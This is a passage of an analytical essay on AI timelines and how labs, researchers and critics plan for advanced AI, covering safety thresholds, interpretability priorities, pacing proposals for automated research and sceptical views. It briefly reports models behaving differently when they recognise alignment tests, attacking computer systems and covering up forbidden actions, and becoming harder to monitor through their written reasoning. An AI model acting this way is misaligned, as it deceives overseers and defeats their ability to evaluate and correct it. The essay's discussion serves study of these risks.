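Anthropic used its framework this way when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One threshold concerned a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it added filters against dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer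 as an assistant.

Such rules suit people who disagree about dates. Someone with a median forecast of 2030 and someone with a median forecast of 2060 can support the same threshold, because the second person expects it to have little effect for a long time. The rules also let people act on new evidence without having to admit that their forecasts were wrong.

But companies that use thresholds still have to think about time, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks of a certain length, and the safeguards take a year to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, work has to start when models can do tasks about 30% as long. If it doubles every four months, work has to start at an eighth of the length. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and at that pace work has to start at about a seventeenth. A company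 that sets its threshold using last year's rate of progress can start too late if progress has sped up.

Anthropic has responded by adding deadlines for the safeguards themselves. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The method had to be at least as good at finding them in the company's defences against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it paid to look. Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 and finished in October 2026. Without this kind of preparation, a company may reach a threshold and have no option except to pause.

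Tests also fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied this recognition. When they subtracted it, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

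### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

Lindsey's team works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The team's main aim had been to understand these networks fully by breaking them into meaningful parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that this research offered the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

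*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but it has kept some basic science, including research on how models think and how the effects of training carry over to new situations.

Several of the reasons concern existing systems. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Developers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this written reasoning was becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that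 OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than an earlier model. If models do more of their thinking internally, developers need tools that examine the internal activity directly.

The old goal of fully explaining how a model works had also proved difficult, and researchers still hadn't reached it. They were having more success turning a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already used monitors based on tools that do this, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

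Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, and explained more explicitly how much of it was due to timelines. The team thought general AI was likely enough within two to five years that they especially valued work that would be useful by then. But they thought they would want quick feedback even if general AI were 20 years away, because research can easily seem to be making progress when it isn't.

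They gave their own work as an example. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many simpler components that people might be able to interpret. The components became more accurate at reconstructing the original activity, but nobody knew what level of accuracy would be useful. When they tried the method on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, they had expected it to produce detectors that worked better in unfamiliar situations, and it generally didn't. It was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

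In terms of the earlier inequality, both teams had lowered their estimate of *V*<sub>slow</sub> as well as raised *P*<sub>slow</sub>, so neither decision was purely a response to timelines. Shorter timelines made the teams less patient with a programme they were already disappointed with.

### Does this starve basic research?

Basic research often takes decades to produce useful results, and researchers who want results in 18 months may stop doing it. Researchers needed about 25 years to show what neural networks could do, and a funder in 1985 with an 18-month horizon would have missed the most important development in AI.

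Eric Horvitz, who had set up the 2009 panel, has argued for both kinds of work. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) called for deep investment in the science of how AI systems work, including why new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. They regretted the growing divide between people who focus on short-term effects and those who focus on long-term ones. They also worried that universities were losing staff and students to industry and lacked the data and computing power to take part in leading research.

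Their complaint is well founded, but it doesn't show that short timelines are the cause. High salaries and expensive computers would draw researchers out of universities even if everyone expected general AI in 2100. Nobody has measured how much slow research shorter timelines have displaced, and some of that research, such as MIRI's programme, had already been going badly.

Google DeepMind's team would also question whether good basic research is as slow as the example of neural networks suggests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps that researchers can test. Neural networks fit this pattern fairly well, because they were already reading handwritten cheques by the 1990s. The team doesn't object to curiosity, but recommends that researchers explore for a fixed period, typically two weeks, and then look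 for a concrete task to check their findings on.

This is sensible advice for most projects, but it favours questions that existing models can answer. A method that works on present systems may fail on stronger ones, as Critch and Krueger worried earlier. For example, little more than two years after the first reasoning models appeared, developers can learn less from a model's written reasoning than they once could.

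The complaint is strongest when everyone changes direction together. A company team has the newest models and has to explain incidents as they happen, so it is well placed to do quick work. A university group can't compete at that but could keep working on questions that take eight years. Google DeepMind's researchers describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't want everyone to abandon it. But if two of the leading company teams have largely stopped working on it, someone else has to fund it, or the field will have little to show for the extra years if general AI arrives late.

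### Slowing down automated AI research

Automated AI research threatens every plan described so far, because it could leave much less time than anyone expected. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 named it one of the most urgent risks. In 2026 the companies started to plan for it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and wasn't inevitable, but could happen before most institutions were ready. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had, on average, from 2021 to 2025. That figure overstates the effect on research, since more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that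 the company wanted AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their successors.

The following month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might push AI's abilities beyond what people could understand or control, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

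The statement's signers wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown, though they didn't call for one. This was the insurance argument of 2015 applied to a new problem. They asked for research on how to gain time for the work proposed in the 2015 letter, on making AI do what people want. Countries that agree to limit automated research would need a way to check what is happening in each other's data centres. If they waited until they needed it, they would have only a few months, which is too little time to develop and negotiate one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, added in a personal comment that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

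In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that its developers had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies with employee-like access, for democratic governments and industry to work together to control the pace, and for cooperation with China on safety without relaxing chip export controls.

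Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into an outline for legislation. He proposes that the law require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It should also limit the pace of frontier development in general and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For the speed limit, he suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop the next one. He still rejects a pause. He thinks that it isn't feasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that careful developers can make AI safe.

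Anthropic adopted part of the plan itself, but with a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the shorter wait as a sign of pressure on the company to keep up in the race. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had let the company move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

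Critics doubted both Amodei and the measures he proposed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei's view that a federal law should let states go further and should not shield companies from lawsuits, but thought Amodei had asserted rather than shown that careful work could make the risks very small.

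Who sets the pace matters less if the proposed wait hardly changes anything. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

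How much a waiting period slows a single company depends on how the delays compound. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the proposed waiting period with the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they are waiting for.

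The difference is large enough to affect which research is worth doing. In the invented example, general AI has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and an 80% chance within eight. If the yearly chance is constant over the first two years and again over the next six, a 126-day delay in its arrival would raise the slow project's value from 0.60 to 0.65, still well below the quick project's 0.83. A two-year delay would bring them almost level, with the slow project at 0.95 and the quick one at 1.00.

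## Who still rejects near-term planning, and on what grounds?

A waiting period between models is worth arguing about only if general AI might arrive soon and would change a great deal. Many researchers reject at least one of these premises. Some think present methods will never produce general AI. Others expect very capable systems but think society will absorb them over decades, as it did electricity. Still others think general AI is too vague an idea to plan around and distracts from harms that AI already causes. People often call all these critics skeptics, though they disagree about how capable AI will become. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" in his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* He compared AI to the industrial revolution in scale but argued that its effects would be gradual.

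### Will present methods reach general AI?

Yann LeCun is the best-known researcher to answer no. In a talk in March 2023, when he was still at Meta, he argued that the mistakes of language models must pile up, because a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of leading the answer astray, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

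If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct a bad step, and their accuracy generally rises as their reasoning gets longer, whereas the formula predicts that it should collapse. These models still write one token at a time, the feature LeCun blamed, although the reinforcement learning used to train them could be called the redesign he asked for.

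Another of his predictions failed sooner. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. By 2023 language models were correctly answering that the object moves.

LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still considers language models a dead end. But his reasons have narrowed. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepted in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training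 for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

The evidence so far supports his narrower claim. But the abilities he has conceded, programming and mathematics, make up much of AI research, and the shortest timelines depend on them. If language models can automate enough of that research, they might help find the world models he thinks are missing.

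Despite his doubts about the method, LeCun doesn't have a very long timeline. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, which he noted was close to Sam Altman's estimate at the time, though he thought it could take much longer. Someone with that forecast has good reason to prepare, unless they think the result will be harmless. LeCun seems to think it will be, judging by the title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His disagreement with Anthropic is therefore at least as much about how dangerous human-level AI will be as about when it will arrive.

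LeCun also has a commercial interest, like the company heads he criticises. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that he was raising $1 billion for his company when he warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. No such collapse had happened by early December, but six months is a short time to judge such a warning.

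Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued more generally, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), that four mistakes had repeatedly made researchers overconfident. They treated success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. They assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. They misled themselves by saying that a program "reads" or "understands". And they thought that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, and so a machine could have it without a body.

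Mitchell's warning about easy and hard tasks has held up best. AI can now settle famous open problems in mathematics, but it still can't learn to drive with a few hours of practice, as the teenager in LeCun's example can. Her warning about narrow tasks looks weaker than it did in 2021, because training on the very narrow task of predicting the next token led to systems that translate, write programs and pass exams. Language models have also learned a great deal of everyday knowledge without having bodies. Mitchell gave no dates to check her against, and her paper remains a good list of reasons to distrust a demonstration.

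Gary Marcus has been more willing to take a definite position. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and GPT-4 came out a year later. He was partly right about pretraining, which improved little at OpenAI for almost three years after GPT-4, but reasoning models kept progress going in the meantime.

A few months later Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no general AI in 2029. He proposed five tests, and a machine would have to pass three for Musk to win. Musk didn't take the bet, but the tests are still useful. No machine can yet work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Machines are much closer to converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, now that important new results come with proofs in Lean. Agents write programs longer than 10,000 lines, though Marcus required them to be free of bugs, a standard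 few human programmers meet. The other two tests, following the plot of a film and of a novel, depend mainly on how strict the judges are. A machine could therefore pass three tests, and meet Marcus's own standard, before any machine can pass the cooking test.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Critics often cite a survey by AAAI, the society that organized the 2009 panel, as evidence that most of the profession agrees with LeCun and Marcus. The survey appeared in a report on the future of AI research by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). They included Brooks, Etzioni and Russell, as well as four members of the 2009 panel, Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Tambe. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

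In response to one question, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general AI. The question didn't cover when general AI would arrive, or whether it ever would. Researchers who expected someone to invent the missing method by 2028 should have answered "very unlikely", as should those who thought general AI was impossible.

The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, while the first reasoning models were coming out. Respondents who took the phrase to mean larger models with more pretraining may well have been right to doubt that these would lead to general AI, since developers needed a different kind of training to get from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. It was a much bolder claim to doubt neural networks trained by prediction and reinforcement learning, and results since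 then have made that claim less plausible but have not refuted it.

Even the number of people behind the 76% is uncertain. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the figure as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose public perceptions of AI, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If about a third chose general AI, the 76% would be roughly 120 people, who picked the subject because it interested them.

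The survey also contains a prediction that is easier to test. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, relying on explicit rules and logic like the programs of the 1960s. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone wouldn't be enough for general AI. In mathematics, at least, the prediction about symbolic reasoning has done badly. Neural networks now find proofs of famous conjectures, and the symbolic part is mostly the software that checks them. Marcus replied in 2025 that a language model using such tools is already a hybrid of the kind he had recommended. He has a point, but if any model with a calculator counts as a hybrid, almost no result could have contradicted the prediction.

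*AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of the AAAI report that Brooks led, found that 79% of respondents disagreed that current perceptions of AI match reality, but the question didn't specify whether people overrate or underrate AI. The chapter took the result to mean that people overrate it, which fits the respondents' complaints about hype. Henry Kautz, who led another chapter, told Gizmodo that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimate the best systems and are a year or two out of date. Brooks's chapter also cited an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that, as of November 2024, hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. The leading AI companies' revenue has grown enormously since then, so any disappointment has not stopped customers from buying.

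Many of the respondents evidently wanted rules for general AI even though they didn't expect current methods to produce it. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 82% thought that general AI developed by private companies should be under public control, although 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were ready.

### Capable AI with slow effects

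Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor accept much more about AI's abilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people controlled. They divide progress into the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

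Electricity is a good example of what they mean. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

Faster invention may not help much, because the parts of a process that AI doesn't speed up come to take most of the time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four to discover and six to test on patients. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the drug still takes 6.4 years. Even if discovery were instantaneous, it would take six.

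If society adapts this slowly, governments have time to respond with ordinary policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, so that society can withstand harm whether or not anyone can prevent it at the source. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling it. They think such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and could add to the inequality that earlier technologies produced.

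Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, and weakest for AI companies. A company that develops a coding agent can give it to its own engineers the same day, without waiting for regulatory approval or clinical trials. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests that adoption there has been quick. Automated AI research could therefore advance considerably before most of the economy had adapted to the previous generation of models.

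A slow average effect also doesn't rule out a sudden accident. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions before the rest of the economy had adopted them. These incidents are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that people could stay in control without technical breakthroughs, though resilient computer systems would also have helped.

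Some replies to the "normal technology" view accept most of its facts but reject the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting something close to general AI over the next few decades. If that interpretation is right, his timeline may not be far from the median forecast of 2047 in AI Impacts' survey of researchers.

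The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including manage other AIs. If it does, it could also reorganise a factory or a hospital, so any delay caused by a shortage of human effort would shrink. That is right, but some delays have other causes. Patients in a trial take time to recover or relapse, and voters and judges may refuse to hurry.

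Narayanan and Kapoor's central prediction can't be tested yet. AI has had little visible effect on national output or employment so far, but forecasters with short timelines, such as Benjamin Todd, mostly expected that too. Narayanan and Kapoor also made two narrower predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025 found that superforecasters still outperformed the best language model, but its trend line projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Matching superforecasters wouldn't refute the prediction, though clearly outperforming them would.

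It is harder to say what would refute the whole view. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed their minds about the direction of AI. This was honest, since the disappointment had brought them readers. But by the same reasoning, an excellent model wouldn't count against their thesis, so critics have to look for evidence in how quickly organisations change.

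Both men's views have shifted somewhat in 2026. In the original essay they rejected scenarios of very fast progress and saw no need to look beyond the world they had described. In his July lecture, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

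By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were setting up a non-profit called STABL, which they announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The first question on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improving AI. They think most existing tests exaggerate that progress because they use tasks whose results are easy to check. In their first experiments, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. METR similarly found that models designed useless tests of AI. If reviewers start accepting such papers, that would be evidence against the team's own forecast.

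They also wrote in November that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". They mean reforms such as finding safe ways to test drugs faster, and they still favour these over relying mainly on slower AI development. But reforming medicine, law and government because of AI is no longer quite the ordinary policy that the word "normal" suggests.

### Is general AI the wrong goal?

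*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a different objection, which doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. It argues that research communities should choose their goals for good scientific, engineering or social reasons, and that the idea of general AI makes this harder in six ways.

The paper argues that people use the term "general AI" for different things, so they seem to agree when they don't. It says that a vague goal also encourages bad science, since nobody can say what result would count as failure. In its view, researchers treat the choice of goal as purely technical, although it involves judgements about what is good for society, and they adopt goals because of funding and fashion rather than merit. It also objects that they put off deciding what a system is for by saying that it will be general, and that they leave out people whose knowledge or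 interests don't fit the goal. The paper recommends several specific goals instead of one, a variety of approaches, and more participation by people outside the field.

A good deal of evidence supports the complaint about vagueness. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined general AI by profit, and AI Impacts got very different dates when it asked about tasks than when it asked about occupations. In 2026 researchers were arguing over whether general AI, the field's main goal, already existed.

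But people can plan for more precise milestones. A company can prepare safeguards for a model that gives significant help with biological weapons, and a government can require a report when AI does most of a laboratory's research, without defining general AI. The term's vagueness is a reason to stop using it in contracts and laws, but a much weaker reason not to prepare. People who think general AI is a bad goal can still plan for it, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it anyway. The paper's recommendations are mainly about what researchers should aim for, so they don't settle what everyone else should prepare for.

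Some critics also question where the idea came from. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi wrote that present debates grow out of 1990s science fiction, especially Vinge's, and called it a scandal that this dream still shapes them. Vinge popularized the idea, but he was quoting an argument Good made in 1965, and the Dartmouth proposal had listed self-improving machines as a research topic in 1955. If the idea had come from fiction, that would be a reason to ask for better evidence, and there has been much more of it since 2023.

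### What AI researchers worry about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed AI researchers to test whether the people who dominate public debate represent the profession's views. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. When they first released the results, they wrote that researchers' varied opinions were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

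O'Donovan and colleagues' main evidence is how researchers answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named a risk to human existence. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together these come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, the largest single category. Combining categories also raises the totals for other worries, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of harmful or careless use. The team is right that most researchers have nearer concerns, but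 3% understates the share of researchers whose main worry is very powerful AI.

A person's greatest worry is also weak evidence of which other risks they take seriously. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, as Scientific American noted. Someone can believe that and still name misinformation as their main concern, because it is already happening. Dietterich and O'Donovan's team both object that the AI Impacts questions push people towards extreme outcomes. An open question avoids that problem, but it can't measure how likely people think those outcomes are.

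The researchers' views on whether general AI is coming were closer to those of the loud voices than the team's summary suggests. About 51% agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. The survey didn't define general AI or specify a date, so these answers don't show that the researchers expected it soon. Believing it inevitable was also associated more with enthusiasm than with fear. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

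The team suggests that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people close to a technology are less certain about it than people further away. In support of this, 7% of researchers in companies named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of those in universities. But the company researchers worked at all kinds of firms, and staff at the leading laboratories, who are closest to the newest models, have tended to give early dates for general AI. The researchers also answered the survey before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and only about 5% of those invited completed it. The survey is good evidence that the profession had varied opinions in 2024, but weak evidence of what it thinks now.

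O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This distraction objection assumes that attention to one kind of risk takes attention from the other. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested that assumption in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about existing harms such as bias and misinformation. Readers still worried more about those existing harms than about catastrophe.

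The AAAI report also rejected a strict choice between immediate harms and long-term risks. Its chapter on ethics and safety argued that AI can already be unsafe, and that it would also be wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. The chapter traced the split partly to the AI winters, after which researchers avoided speculating about the future and left the subject to outsiders such as Bostrom. About 56% of respondents to the chapter's questions wanted more coordination between the people who study immediate harms and those who study long-term risks. However, money and legislative time are more limited than readers' capacity for worry, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on how governments or funders divide them.
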